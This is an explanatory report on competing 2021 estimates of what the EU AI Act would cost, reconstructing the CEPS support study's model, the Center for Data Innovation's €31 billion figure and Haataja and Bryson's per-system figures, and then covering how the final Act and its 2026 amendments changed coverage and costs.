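# Haataja and Bryson's 2021 estimate of what the EU AI Act would cost

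## The €31 billion estimate and the Commission study behind it

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, estimated that the EU's proposed AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. A month later Meeri Haataja, a specialist in AI governance, and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson replied with *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, which gives much lower figures for individual organisations. Both estimates used the same cost study, which the European Commission had commissioned while preparing the law.

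### The draft law

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Commission, which proposes EU legislation, published a draft on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states adopted an amended version in 2024. The 2021 cost estimates all concern the draft.

The draft sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few outright, such as social scoring by public authorities. The next tier is high-risk systems, which could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. An annex lists the areas where they occur: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration and the courts. AI that serves as a safety component in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices, also counts as high-risk. Some other systems, such as chatbots, face only transparency requirements.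 The draft proposes voluntary codes of conduct for everything else.

Most of the cost falls on the high-risk group. Before such a system goes on sale, it must meet requirements on training data, documentation, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. Either the provider or an officially designated outside organisation (a notified body) then checks that it does, in a conformity assessment. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Providers of high-risk systems also need a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. An organisation that only uses the system in its work, called the "user" in the draft and the "deployer" in the final Act, has lighter duties.

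The law firm Reed Smith pointed out in *The proposed European regulation on artificial intelligence* (2021) that the draft covers anyone who puts a system on the EU market, wherever they are based. Fines run up to €30 million or 6% of annual turnover.

### How the Commission's study built its numbers

Two documents accompanied the draft, and the dispute arises partly because people confuse them. In the *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021), the European Commission justifies its proposal. The cost model comes from the other document, a support study by the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, titled *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. Before the text of the draft was public, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated in this study the cost of five requirements that the Commission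 had sketched in a White Paper of February 2020.

Their model has one line:

total cost = (value of the European AI market ÷ value of one AI unit) × compliance cost per unit

The "AI unit" is a hypothetical average system that costs €170,000 to develop. Published price guides for custom AI ranged from about €5,000 to €250,000, which left wide latitude in choosing a figure, but Renda and colleagues regarded the exact value as secondary. They asked experts to judge compliance costs relative to a system of that size, and a €340,000 system counts as two units. The €170,000 in effect cancels out, so the compliance cost becomes a fixed percentage of all spending on AI. Any error in that percentage changes every total in the same proportion.

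The team calculated the cost per unit by breaking each requirement into office tasks (reading the rules, checking data, holding meetings), taking standard times for those tasks from a German government method, and multiplying the times by a wage of €32 an hour. They then added the costs of staff and purchases.

| Requirement | What goes into the cost | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 hours of work | €2,763 |
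| Documents and record-keeping | 37 hours, plus 5% of a data officer's post | €4,390 |
| Provision of information | 113 hours of work | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 hours, software, plus 10% of a data scientist's post | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 hours, security testing, plus 5% of a data scientist's post | €10,733 |
| Total | | €29,277 |

The total is 17.2% of €170,000, which is where the "17%" in later arguments comes from. Some of the inputs are uncertain. Participants in the team's workshops thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists, but the team kept it as an EU average. The team also concedes that the standard tables hardly apply to human oversight, since nobody could yet know what kind of oversight the law would require or whether systems would need a redesign.

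Renda and colleagues call €29,277 an annual cost, but in their projection they multiply it only by the number of units that firms build in a given year. A unit built in 2021 therefore adds nothing to the projected cost for 2022, although the largest single item, a fifth of a full-time post, looks like a recurring expense.

To estimate the size of the market, the team used two commercial forecasts and assigned Europe 22% of the world total, its share of the AI software market. In the lower forecast, European AI investment grows from €3.5 billion in 2020 to €31.7 billion in 2025. In the upper one, it grows from €10.7 billion to €66.3 billion. The team thought the upper forecast more likely because it was newer and included the pandemic's push towards digital tools. If the law covered every AI system in Europe, compliance at 17.2% of investment would cost between €5.5 billion and €11.4 billion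 in 2025.

The first of two reductions removes the business-as-usual share, the part of the cost that firms would have paid anyway. The team had no survey of what firms already did, so it ranked 17 sectors by how heavily they rely on data, reasoning that data-heavy sectors already follow many of the practices the law requires. It assumed that the IT sector could avoid half the cost and scaled the others down from that ceiling (transport starts at under 6%). It also assumed how quickly they would catch up. The average saving rises from 9% in 2020 to 36% in 2025, when a unit costs €18,629, or 11% of its value.

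The second reduction is much larger and has much less support. Renda and colleagues assumed that 10% of AI systems are high-risk and that these systems cost the same as others. They say that the true proportion is unknown and depends on the legal definition. With both reductions, the estimated cost for 2025 is between €347 million and €726 million.

The team estimated that conformity assessment would add €23,000 per unit, or €16,800 for products that already have to pass another EU assessment, and guessed that 70% of products fall in the cheaper group. Under the upper forecast, this doubles the cost for 2025 to about €1.5 billion.

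### The Center's report

In the Center's report, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Benjamin Mueller, then a senior policy analyst there, called the draft potentially the world's most restrictive regulation of AI. His case starts from European firms' low use of AI. In the accompanying press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, he put adoption at about 7% of non-financial businesses, against a Commission target of 75% by the end of the decade. By his reasoning, a law that makes AI more expensive across more than a third of the non-financial economy would work directly against that target.

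The main estimates are €10.9 billion a year in compliance costs by 2025, €31 billion over five years, and a fall in AI investment of almost 20%. For a small business with a turnover of €10 million, one high-risk product would cost up to €400,000, or about 40% of its profits, which implies a profit margin of 10%.

Mueller also said that his estimate left out some losses. The text on the website of ITIF, the Center's parent organisation, lists investment that never reaches European start-ups, slower digitisation and entrepreneurs leaving for countries with fewer hurdles. The press release adds lower productivity growth. He thought these losses could not be quantified, so in his own terms €31 billion is the smaller part of the damage.

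But the investment claim is in tension with the compliance claim, because compliance costs that grow with AI spending would also fall with it. If investment fell by 20%, the €31 billion would become about €25 billion. Renda and colleagues had already noted that compliance costs fall when money moves out of the regulated market. The press release does not show how the 20% was derived. It is close to the 17% overhead, but a firm with a fixed budget facing 17% higher prices would buy roughly 15% less AI, so something else would have to deter investment for it to drop by almost 20%.

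ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a think tank in Washington. It describes itself as nonprofit and nonpartisan, while Haataja and Bryson call the Center a high-profile US lobbyist. A hostile opinion piece in The Next Web, *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy with ‘warnings’* (2021), listed ITIF board members from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Facebook, Oracle and Qualcomm, mostly from their government-affairs or public-policy departments. The evidence on funding is thinner. Mitra, in *European Union’s Artificial Intelligence Law Could Cost Over $36 Billion*, names Apple, Amazon and Microsoft as funders of the Center but cites no source. Companies that sell AI in Europe have an obvious interest in the cost estimate, but anyone with the support study can check the calculation.

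### Working the sum

The table follows the study's upper forecast for the EU, in billions of euros.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment | 15.5 | 22.2 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 66.3 | 182.0 |
| Compliance, every system, no reduction | 2.7 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 7.9 | 11.4 | 31.3 |
| After the business-as-usual reduction | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 24.2 |
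| High-risk systems only (10%) | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 2.4 |
| The same, with conformity assessment | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 1.14 | 1.45 | 4.4 |

Mueller almost certainly got his €31 billion from the second row, though this is a reconstruction. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021), written by the study's own team, says he "probably" multiplied 17% by the upper forecast and criticizes him for not clearly explaining his choice. A Commission official gave the same account to the news site Tech Monitor. Mueller, replying there, defended his assumptions and did not dispute the method.

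The yearly figure of €10.9 billion matches the study less closely. The row ends at €11.4 billion in 2025, a flat 17% of that year's investment is €11.3 billion, and no European row in the study contains €10.9 billion. His inputs for 2025 must have differed slightly from the published table. The gap is about 4%, too small to matter to the argument. Tech Monitor presents the €10.9 billion as the fall in investment, while the press release gives it as the annual cost of compliance.

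In the last column, the business-as-usual reduction removes less than a quarter of the cost, because the full 36% applies only in 2025 and the earlier years save less. Restricting the law to 10% of systems removes 90% of the remaining cost. Most of the difference between €31 billion and €2.4 billion therefore comes from the 10% assumption, for which the study gives no evidence.

Mueller did not always choose the higher number. He used the upper forecast, which was the study's preferred one; the lower forecast gives €13.6 billion for the same row. He also seems to have left conformity assessment out of the total. Including its cost for every system, as he did with compliance, would have added about €20 billion.

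### The objections and Mueller's replies

Within days, the Commission called the report flawed, mainly because Mueller had applied the cost of the heavy duties to all AI investment, when those duties apply only to high-risk systems. CEPS repeated this objection in September and added that the Commission expected 5–15% of systems to be high-risk. Applying that range to the study's upper forecast gives a cost of €1.2 billion to €3.6 billion over five years, excluding conformity assessment.

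Mueller answered that the 10% was arbitrary. He had added up the output of the sectors that the high-risk list touches (education, finance, health, IT, technical and scientific work, social work, critical infrastructure) and found that up to 35% of the European economy was exposed, or about €3.4 trillion of activity. He said the share would tend to grow because the definitions were vague and regulators could lengthen the list.

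The 35% is hard to defend as a measure of coverage. CEPS pointed out that in education the draft covers systems that assess students or decide who gets a place. A school's timetabling software counts towards Mueller's 35% but is not subject to the high-risk rules. The 35% also doesn't support the headline estimate, since 35% of €31.3 billion is €11 billion over the whole five years, or €8.5 billion after the business-as-usual reduction.

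His objection to the 10% is stronger, and CEPS accepted that other researchers could reasonably challenge that figure. In *More Than Meets The AI*, published in December 2021, Barczentewicz and Mueller argued that the draft defined AI so broadly, including logic-based and statistical methods, that a school's spreadsheet macro for checking whether applicants live in its catchment area would be a high-risk AI system. If they read the draft correctly, the percentage is not the only problem. The law would also cover spending missing from the €182 billion, because market forecasts count what analysts call AI, and none includes the macro. Adding that spending would raise the estimate little, since such tools are cheap and the model sets compliance costs at 17% of spending, but it may be a poor model for them.

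On business-as-usual costs, the Commission argued that normal companies have to make their products robust and accurate anyway if they want to sell them. Mueller replied that this, if true, undermines the need for the law. The Commission answered that safety and fundamental rights cannot depend on companies' good will. Mueller's reply has some force as a point about whether to legislate, because the law changes less if firms already do much of what it requires. But it doesn't defend his total, since money that firms would spend anyway is not a cost of the Act.

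CEPS also objected to Mueller's sourcing of the 17% figure, which comes from the support study. Mueller had attributed it to the Commission's impact assessment, citing page numbers that do not exist there. The impact assessment gives a lower figure. According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the Commission put the extra cost at 6–10% of investment in high-risk systems, including the cost of verifying compliance, and called this a theoretical maximum. According to the same paper, the total could still be higher, partly because the estimate omits transparency duties and voluntary codes.

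The critics' case against the €400,000 figure for a small firm was weaker than they thought. The figure comes from one expert, Koen Cobbaert of Philips, who described a company with 100 employees bringing a single medical device to market. Without a quality management system, such a company would pay up to €330,050 to set one up and get the product through assessment, then €71,400 a year to maintain the system. CEPS suspected that Mueller had simply added the two amounts, and said the study's original numbers were different. But the study also adds them, giving a first-year cost of €264,400 to €401,450.

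Mueller used the wrong firm size. He defines a small business as having up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. For a firm with 50 employees, Renda and colleagues estimated a cost of €216,000 to €319,000. If the firm already has a quality management system, the range drops to about €159,000 to €202,000.

The Commission thought a firm having to build a quality management system from nothing would be a truly exceptional case. Its official told Tech Monitor that most of the companies concerned were already under product safety law, had such systems and would face no additional costs. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’*, Commission staff give the same reason for leaving quality management out of the impact assessment, while Mueller says his figure includes it. His €400,000 figure does, but the €31 billion does not seem to, because the row it matches covers only the cost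 of the five requirements.

The Commission's own support study contradicts the claim of "no additional costs". In it, a 100-person company that only upgrades an existing quality management system and takes one product through assessment pays €117,750 to €174,800. Mueller replied differently, arguing that the Commission was thinking about existing companies, when the ones that matter for a young technology are those that do not exist yet. He and Barczentewicz developed this argument in December. He also told the Commission to reimburse firms for their quality management systems if it believed they would cost nothing. The study gives him some support. It warned that the upfront expense could keep small firms out of the market, and some interviewees said they might avoid building regulated AI altogether.

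## Haataja and Bryson's lower figures

Haataja and Bryson wanted to know what the draft law would cost a single organisation. They spend most of their paper, dated 27 August 2021, explaining and criticising the Commission's cost analysis, and they also comment on the Center's report. They leave the macroeconomic question for later, so they offer no total to compare with Mueller's €31 billion. A low cost per system could still add up to a high total if the law covers enough systems.

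Haataja is chief executive and co-founder of Saidot, a Finnish company that sells AI governance tools. Bryson is Professor of Ethics and Technology at the Hertie School in Berlin. Both supported the law, though they asked for eight changes to the proposal in *Reflections on the EU's AI Act* (Haataja and Bryson, 2022). They also suggested that small firms would gain more from compliance software than from occasional advice by national authorities. Saidot would profit from a law that makes companies document their AI, so its commercial interest is opposite to that of the companies on ITIF's board.

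### Two documents that count different costs

Haataja and Bryson's main methodological point is that the impact assessment and the support study are separate sources. The Commission took its numbers from the study but chose not to count some categories of cost that the study's 17% figure includes.

The figures in the 2022 article all come from the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021).

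| Who pays | What for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Meeting the requirements, for a typical €170,000 project | €6,000–7,000 |
| Provider | Third-party assessment, if an audited quality management system exists | €3,000–7,500 per system |
| Provider | Self-assessment | €0 |
| Deployer | Human oversight | €5,000–8,000 a year |

Haataja and Bryson also repeat the Commission's percentages, which are 4–5% of the project's cost for the requirements and 2–5% for third-party assessment. Both ranges are slightly high, since dividing the costs by €170,000 gives 3.5–4.1% and 1.8–4.4%. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* gives a figure of 6–10%, which matches the sum of the two rounded ranges. The unrounded sum is about 5–9%. The paper infers that prices of EU products may rise by the same percentage. That would be too high an estimate for most high-risk systems, because their providers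 assess them internally and don't pay an outside assessor.

The Commission's total is the closest alternative to Mueller's. The Commission estimated compliance costs of €100 million to €500 million in 2025, plus about €100 million for verification. Neither amount includes the cost of human oversight.

### From €29,277 to less than €7,000

The Commission started from the support study's €29,277 per system and reached its much lower figure by reassigning one requirement, dropping another and reducing the rest.

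| Step | Left for the provider |
|---|---|
| All five requirements | €29,277 |
| Human oversight (€7,764) moves to the deployer | €21,513 |
| Robustness and accuracy (€10,733) drops out | €10,780 |
| Reduction for business as usual | €6,000–7,000 |

The Commission treats the cost of human oversight, if any, as a running cost for the organisation that uses the system. It leaves out robustness and accuracy because it considers them business as usual, with extra costs only for firms with poor practices. It rounds the sum of the remaining costs, for training data, documentation and information for users, to "around €10 000". It expects about two thirds of that to be additional by 2025, as companies learn to combine legal tasks with ordinary ones. A firm could, for example, add a check for discrimination to its regular testing.

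The European Commission does not explain the two thirds. The figure probably comes from the support study's average business-as-usual saving for 2025, 36.37%, which would reduce €10,780 to €6,859. The choice of requirements and the rough size of the reduction are in the impact assessment, but the link to the 36.37% is an inference.

The deployer's range probably has the same origin. The study's cost for human oversight is €7,764, which rounds to €8,000. Reducing the unrounded figure by 36.37% gives €4,940, or about €5,000. The Commission equates the range with a tenth of a full-time post.

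There are two reasons to think the provider's figure is too low. The first is that Haataja and Bryson describe €6,000–7,000 as an organisation's first compliance cost, but the Commission's estimate is for 2025, after several years of learning. In the support study's projection, the average saving is only about 10% in 2022, the law's assumed first year, so the three requirements would cost about €9,700 that year.

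The Commission also seems to count part of the saving twice. Renda and colleagues calculated the 36% as an average over all five requirements, including robustness and accuracy. When CEPS explained business as usual in September 2021, its example of something companies already do was making their systems accurate. The Commission removes the robustness and accuracy requirement completely, then seems to apply the average saving to what is left. That requirement makes up 36.7% of the €29,277, so removing it already saves as much as the study expected from all existing good practice by 2025.

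If the saving applies only once, to the four requirements that fall on the provider, the cost in 2025 is about €13,700, or 8% of the project. The Commission would object that its figures are a maximum, because providers of high-risk systems face a sceptical public and so already take more care than the average firm. That may be true, but the Commission offers no data on what these providers do. For a competent firm, a range of €7,000 to €14,000 seems safer than €6,000 to €7,000, and even the upper end is less than half of the study's full €29,277.

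### One provider and one deployer

Suppose a software company spends €170,000 on a system that ranks job applicants, and one employer uses it. Recruitment is on the draft's high-risk list, but the company may carry out the conformity assessment itself. Haataja and Bryson's figures imply that the company would pay €6,000–7,000 once and the employer would pay €5,000–8,000 every year. Together they would spend €11,000–15,000 in the first year and €31,000–47,000 over five years, with the employer paying more than 80% of the five-year total.

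The employer's share matters even more when many employers use the product. With 20 employers, the provider's cost stays the same, but the employers together pay €100,000–160,000 a year. The support study's projection leaves this out because it counts oversight once for each system built. There are also many deployers. Haataja and Bryson cite a survey for the Commission in which 60% of organisations said they obtained AI by buying ready-to-use software or systems.

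The annual figure will be too high for some employers. An employer whose recruiters already read every application may need to do little more than train them. But an employer that bought the system to avoid reading applications would lose part of the saving it expected.

Under the draft, a provider of facial recognition for public places would need an outside assessment by a notified body unless it had applied harmonised standards, which are technical standards written to match the law's requirements. The assessment would raise the provider's one-off cost to €9,000–14,500, provided it had a quality management system.

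The table in the article contains no annual cost for providers. Yet Haataja and Bryson say the two main challenges for organisations are deciding who is responsible and keeping documentation up to date throughout the product's life. The €6,000–7,000 may include part of the cost of these updates, because the support study's documentation cost includes 5% of a data officer's post, worth about €3,100 a year. If so, the provider would have to pay that part again each year.

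### The cost of an outside assessment

The €3,000–7,500 for third-party assessment is the weakest of the figures. It covers one to two and a half days for a notified body to read one product's documentation, at €400 an hour. Renda and colleagues list this review as one item in a much longer bill, which they take from Koen Cobbaert's example of a 100-person company with one product.

| Item | No quality management system | Existing system |
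|---|---|---|
| Set up or upgrade the quality management system | €80,100–160,100 | €5,380 |
| Train staff | €1,600 | €1,070 |
| Audit of the quality management system | €32,550–65,100 | €32,550–65,100 |
| Set up an information security management system | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Audit of the information security management system | €32,550 | €32,550 |
| Document the quality management system | €3,200 | €3,200 |
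| Document the product | €10,000–30,000 | €10,000–30,000 |
| **Notified body reviews the product documentation** | **€3,000–7,500** | **€3,000–7,500** |
| Total one-off cost | €193,000–330,050 | €117,750–174,800 |
| Annual cost | €71,400 | €71,400 |

The two column headings in the published table are swapped, so a company that already has a quality management system appears to pay €80,100–160,100 to set one up. The text below that table assigns the higher total to the company without a system, and this report's headings above follow that text.

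For a firm that already has a system, the review accounts for only 2.5–4.3% of the one-off total, but some of the other items are open to dispute. Renda and colleagues include the information security management system because they expect it to become best practice, and they say it would cost less for a product that processes no personal data. Without it, the total falls to €55,200–112,250. Haataja and Bryson assume that the quality management system has already passed its audit, which lowers the total to €22,650–47,150. Documenting the product overlaps with the documentation requirement, which the provider has already paid to meet. Removing that item as well leaves €12,650–17,150, which is still two to four times Haataja and Bryson's figure.

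Leaving out the audit favours Haataja and Bryson. According to the Commission, a firm that has adapted its quality management system to the AI rules must have a notified body audit it every year, at €1,000–2,000 a day. The Commission gives no total because the number of days depends on the firm's size. Cobbaert's figures imply 21 to 42 days for a company of 100 people.

The annual cost, by contrast, is too high for a firm with an existing system. It consists of €9,000 for the yearly audit and €62,400 for a full-time employee to maintain the system. Renda and colleagues write that such a firm would employ this person anyway, but their table includes the salary in both columns. Without the salary, the firm's additional annual cost is at most €9,000.

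The €3,000–7,500 is a reasonable estimate of the notified body's fee for reading the file on one more product, once a company has everything else in place. A company can also spread the firm-wide costs over several products. If those costs did not grow with the number of products, a company that started with no system and brought ten products to market would pay about €31,000–67,000 for each.

Renda and colleagues also priced a different procedure, in which a notified body examines a single product. The €23,000 per unit in their projection comes from this procedure and consists of €4,800 in staff time and €18,200 for 49 hours of outside review, testing and auditing. The Commission's figure covers only the review. Experts in the medical device sector told the team that notified bodies do not offer this kind of examination for software, so most firms would probably have to use the quality management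 system route.

The Commission's comparisons also suggest that €3,000–7,500 is only part of the cost. To put the AI figures in perspective, it cites prices for whole assessments: €25,000–35,000 for a French IT security certificate, an average of €40,000 for a Dutch one and about €25,000 for the conformity assessment of a laptop.

### Why the Commission left the larger costs out

The Commission left out the set-up costs because, as it also argued against Mueller, product safety law already requires most of the companies concerned to have quality management systems. For remote biometric identification, it instead presumed that no customer would risk its reputation on a system without proper quality control.

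The argument is good for medical device manufacturers. It is weaker for biometric identification, where the Commission infers what suppliers do from what customers ought to want. It does not cover the largest group, providers that assess their own products, who also need a quality management system. The company with the applicant-ranking system is one of them. It pays no outside audit fees, and Haataja and Bryson's table lists zero for self-assessment, which is correct only for fees paid to outsiders. If the company had 100 employees and no existing quality management system, Cobbaert's figures imply €81,700–161,700 for set-up and training, then €62,400 a year for someone to run the system.

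The omission matters most for small firms. The Commission compared its figure of €6,000–7,000 with the average annual value added of a small or medium-sized firm, which is €174,000. In the support study's formula, about half of the set-up cost is fixed regardless of firm size. A ten-person company with no quality management system would therefore pay roughly €177,000–252,000 in its first year to get one product through an outside assessment. CEPS itself called such costs relevant, especially for smaller firms. The Commission told Tech Monitor that it agreed new companies need help complying, and pointed to support measures in its Coordinated Plan on AI.

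Cobbaert's estimate also has limits. His industry is heavily regulated, and a small software firm might manage with simpler procedures. When the study team showed the figures to a workshop, six of 11 respondents considered them the most realistic estimates. That is weak support, but the Commission gives no estimate of its own for the cost of a quality management system.

### The authors' judgement

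Haataja and Bryson thought most of the Commission's estimates were reasonable and "in line with our practical experience". They did not say which estimates they doubted or describe the projects they had in mind. Haataja's work at Saidot gives the judgement some weight, particularly on documentation, but nobody else can check it.

Haataja and Bryson also warned that costs could become disproportionately high if legislators required third-party checks for more systems, and they asked for a review of the cost to all parties. The warning is hard to reconcile with their table, in which a third-party check adds at most €7,500 to a €170,000 project. It makes much more sense with the support study's figures, because a provider moved from self-assessment to third-party assessment would have to pay for audits as well as the third-party review. Cobbaert put the audit of the quality management system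 alone at €32,550 or more.

By 2023 Haataja and Bryson's concern had shifted to deployers. In *The European Parliament’s AI Regulation* (2023), they still considered the burden in the Commission's draft "rather light-weight" compared with other sectors. But the Parliament now wanted deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, consult representatives of the people affected and notify the authorities. They feared that extending serious obligations to so many more organisations would raise costs enormously and make compliance less likely, and they called for an impact assessment of the amendments. They too used the example of recruitment, where each employer would have to carry out its own assessment even if the provider had already shown that the system complied with the Act.

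## How much AI the final Act covers

Calculating the total cost from the cost per system requires knowing what share of AI is high-risk. In 2021 both sides had to guess that share from a draft of the law. The EU adopted the law in 2024 as the *Artificial Intelligence Act* and amended it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table shows what happened to the provisions that determine who bears the main costs.

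| | 2021 draft | 2024 Act | 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI (Article 3) | Software developed with listed techniques, including logic-based and statistical ones | A machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs | No change |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | Eight areas | The same eight areas, with more uses in them | No change |
| Exemption (Article 6(3)) | None | Listed systems that pose no significant risk | Shorter registration entry |
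| AI in regulated products (Article 6(1)) | Safety components of products that need an outside assessment | The same | Narrower "safety component"; machinery moves to its own law |
| Listed uses that may need a notified body (Article 43) | Remote biometric identification | Also biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | No change |

### What moved in and out

The new definition largely answers Barczentewicz and Mueller's complaint that the draft covered nearly all software. It requires that an AI system "infers", and a recital excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, so the school's spreadsheet macro is no longer AI. Two of their other examples are excluded for the same reason: a recruitment website that alerts applicants who lack a required licence, and a government chatbot that follows a pre-programmed decision tree. A bank's tool for finding case files may still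 be AI, but it is not high-risk because it does not assess anyone's creditworthiness. Their last example, a city's road-pricing and traffic-light system that includes a regression model, is probably AI, but it is high-risk only if it counts as a safety component.

It is still unclear exactly which systems the definition covers. In its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the European Commission declines to list all AI systems and calls for each one to be judged on its own characteristics. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle a dispute.

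But the list of high-risk uses grew. It now includes emotion recognition, the pricing of life and health insurance, the monitoring of students during exams, and systems meant to influence how people vote. It no longer includes a few uses, such as police tools for detecting deepfakes.

The Article 6(3) exemption is new and could matter more than either change. A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or does preparatory work for a later assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Software that ranks job applicants therefore stays high-risk, while software that files applications under the right vacancy probably does not. A provider that uses the exemption must still document its reasoning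 and register the system, so the exemption reduces the cost but does not eliminate it.

How many systems are exempt depends on how regulators interpret those conditions, and official guidance is late. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by February 2026. In late May the Commission had only a draft, which was open for comment until 23 June, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026).

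Outside assessment remains rare among the listed uses. Only biometric systems may need a notified body, and their providers can assess themselves if they apply harmonised standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one of these standards, on quality management. If the rest aren't published in time, biometric providers will have to pay a notified body. Providers in the other seven areas won't, so the support study's estimate of conformity assessment costs is too high for them.

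The 2026 amendments narrow the Act's coverage of AI in products. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. That exception may well cover the traffic lights. AI in machinery leaves the Act's main high-risk rules, but the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery regulation by August 2028. Machine builders will therefore pay to comply with a different law, and an estimate that covers only the AI Act will leave out those costs.

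### Evidence on the high-risk share

The Commission expected 5–15% of systems to be high-risk, and the support study assumed 10%. Two German classifications now provide better evidence than an assumption, and both give higher figures.

The older one is appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a white paper from an initiative that helps companies adopt AI. It covers 106 systems for use in ordinary business functions. The team classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but could not decide on the remaining 40%, so the high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. Many of the unclear cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. appliedAI wanted negotiators to write clearer rules, and a large unclear group supported its argument. The team also worked from the drafts available then. According to the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, the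 2023 analysis did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption, which can only lower the high-risk share.

The larger classification came after the Act. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a study funded by the Bavarian digital ministry and published by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, examined 628 German AI start-ups using legal analysis, a language model and manual checks. Of the 559 that could be classified, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had only transparency duties and 48.3% were low-risk. Depending on how the other 69 would be classified, the high-risk share of the whole sample is between 23% and 34%.

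That figure is a share of companies, not of AI systems. The institute classified each start-up by its riskiest use of AI, so a firm with one hiring tool and three harmless products counts as high-risk. The share of systems is probably lower, and how much lower depends on how many start-ups sell more than one product. Start-ups are also a small and specific part of the market.

The support study's model needs a share of spending, which neither classification measures. If high-risk systems cost more than average to build, which is plausible for medical devices, their share of spending would exceed their share of systems. With those reservations, 10% looks too low, and a central guess of about 20% fits the evidence better. Mueller's 35% falls inside appliedAI's range only by coincidence, because it is a share of the economy.

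The next table applies different high-risk shares to the study's upper forecast for 2021–2025. The last column includes the cost of conformity assessment for every high-risk system, so it is an upper limit within the model.

| High-risk share | Where the share comes from | Five-year cost, after business as usual | With conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Commission, low end | €1.2 billion | €2.2 billion |
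| 10% | Support study | €2.4 billion | €4.4 billion |
| 15% | Commission, high end | €3.6 billion | €6.6 billion |
| 18% | appliedAI, clear cases only | €4.4 billion | €8.0 billion |
| 25.4% | appliedAI Institute, start-ups | €6.1 billion | €11.2 billion |
| 35% | Mueller's share of the economy | €8.5 billion | €15.5 billion |
| 58% | appliedAI, all unclear cases included | €14.0 billion | €25.6 billion |
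| 100% | Every system | €24.2 billion | €44.2 billion |

At the start-up share, the cost is two and a half times the study's figure and about a fifth of Mueller's. The cost would reach €31 billion after the business-as-usual reduction only if about 70% of AI were high-risk and providers paid for conformity assessment of every high-risk system. No high-risk share in the German data is close to 70%.

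### Duties that neither estimate priced

The final Act also contains duties that the draft lacked or had in a lighter form. Some apply to organisations with no high-risk system, so a larger high-risk share would not account for the cost of those duties.

Article 27 keeps the fundamental rights assessment that worried Haataja and Bryson in 2023, but in a much narrower form. It applies to deployers that are public bodies, private firms providing public services, or organisations using AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A private employer that buys the applicant-ranking system does not have to carry out the assessment, but it must give oversight to competent staff, keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system. Of these tasks, the Commission's estimate of €5,000–8,000 a year covers only human oversight. The 2026 amendments let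 deployers reuse parts of an existing data protection assessment and provide for a questionnaire template, which should help banks and insurers most.

**AI literacy.** Article 4 applies to the staff of every provider and deployer, whatever the risk of the system. The 2024 text required firms to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. Since July 2026 they need only take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing any particular level. The cost per person is small but adds up across a workforce. At the support study's wage of €32 an hour, half a day of training for 100 employees costs €12,800 in working time, roughly twice what the Commission expected a provider to spend on one high-risk system. A firm can probably meet the softer duty for less.

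The draft already required chatbots to identify themselves, and the final Act adds that providers must mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. These transparency duties apply to about as many of the German start-ups as the high-risk rules do. They are far lighter, but neither 2021 estimate includes a figure for them.

**General-purpose models.** The draft had no rules for models that can serve many purposes, such as those behind ChatGPT. Under the final Act, providers of these models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models, by default those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must also evaluate and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

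The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, published the best-known estimate of what such rules cost, *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, in December 2023. It estimates that compliance costs 0.07–1.34% of the investment in a model. The euro amounts for compliance below are sums of the analysis's separate cost items.

| Training compute (operations) | Investment in the model | Compliance | Share |
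|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

For the smallest of these models, The Future Society assumed five extra staff for three months of internal testing, at San Francisco salaries of €200,000 to €425,000 a year. Each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the testing by a third. External evaluation costs €101,000 to €410,000, including an allowance for failing the first attempt. Documentation and a quality management system add a flat €360,000, which the team adapted from the 2021 figures for high-risk systems.

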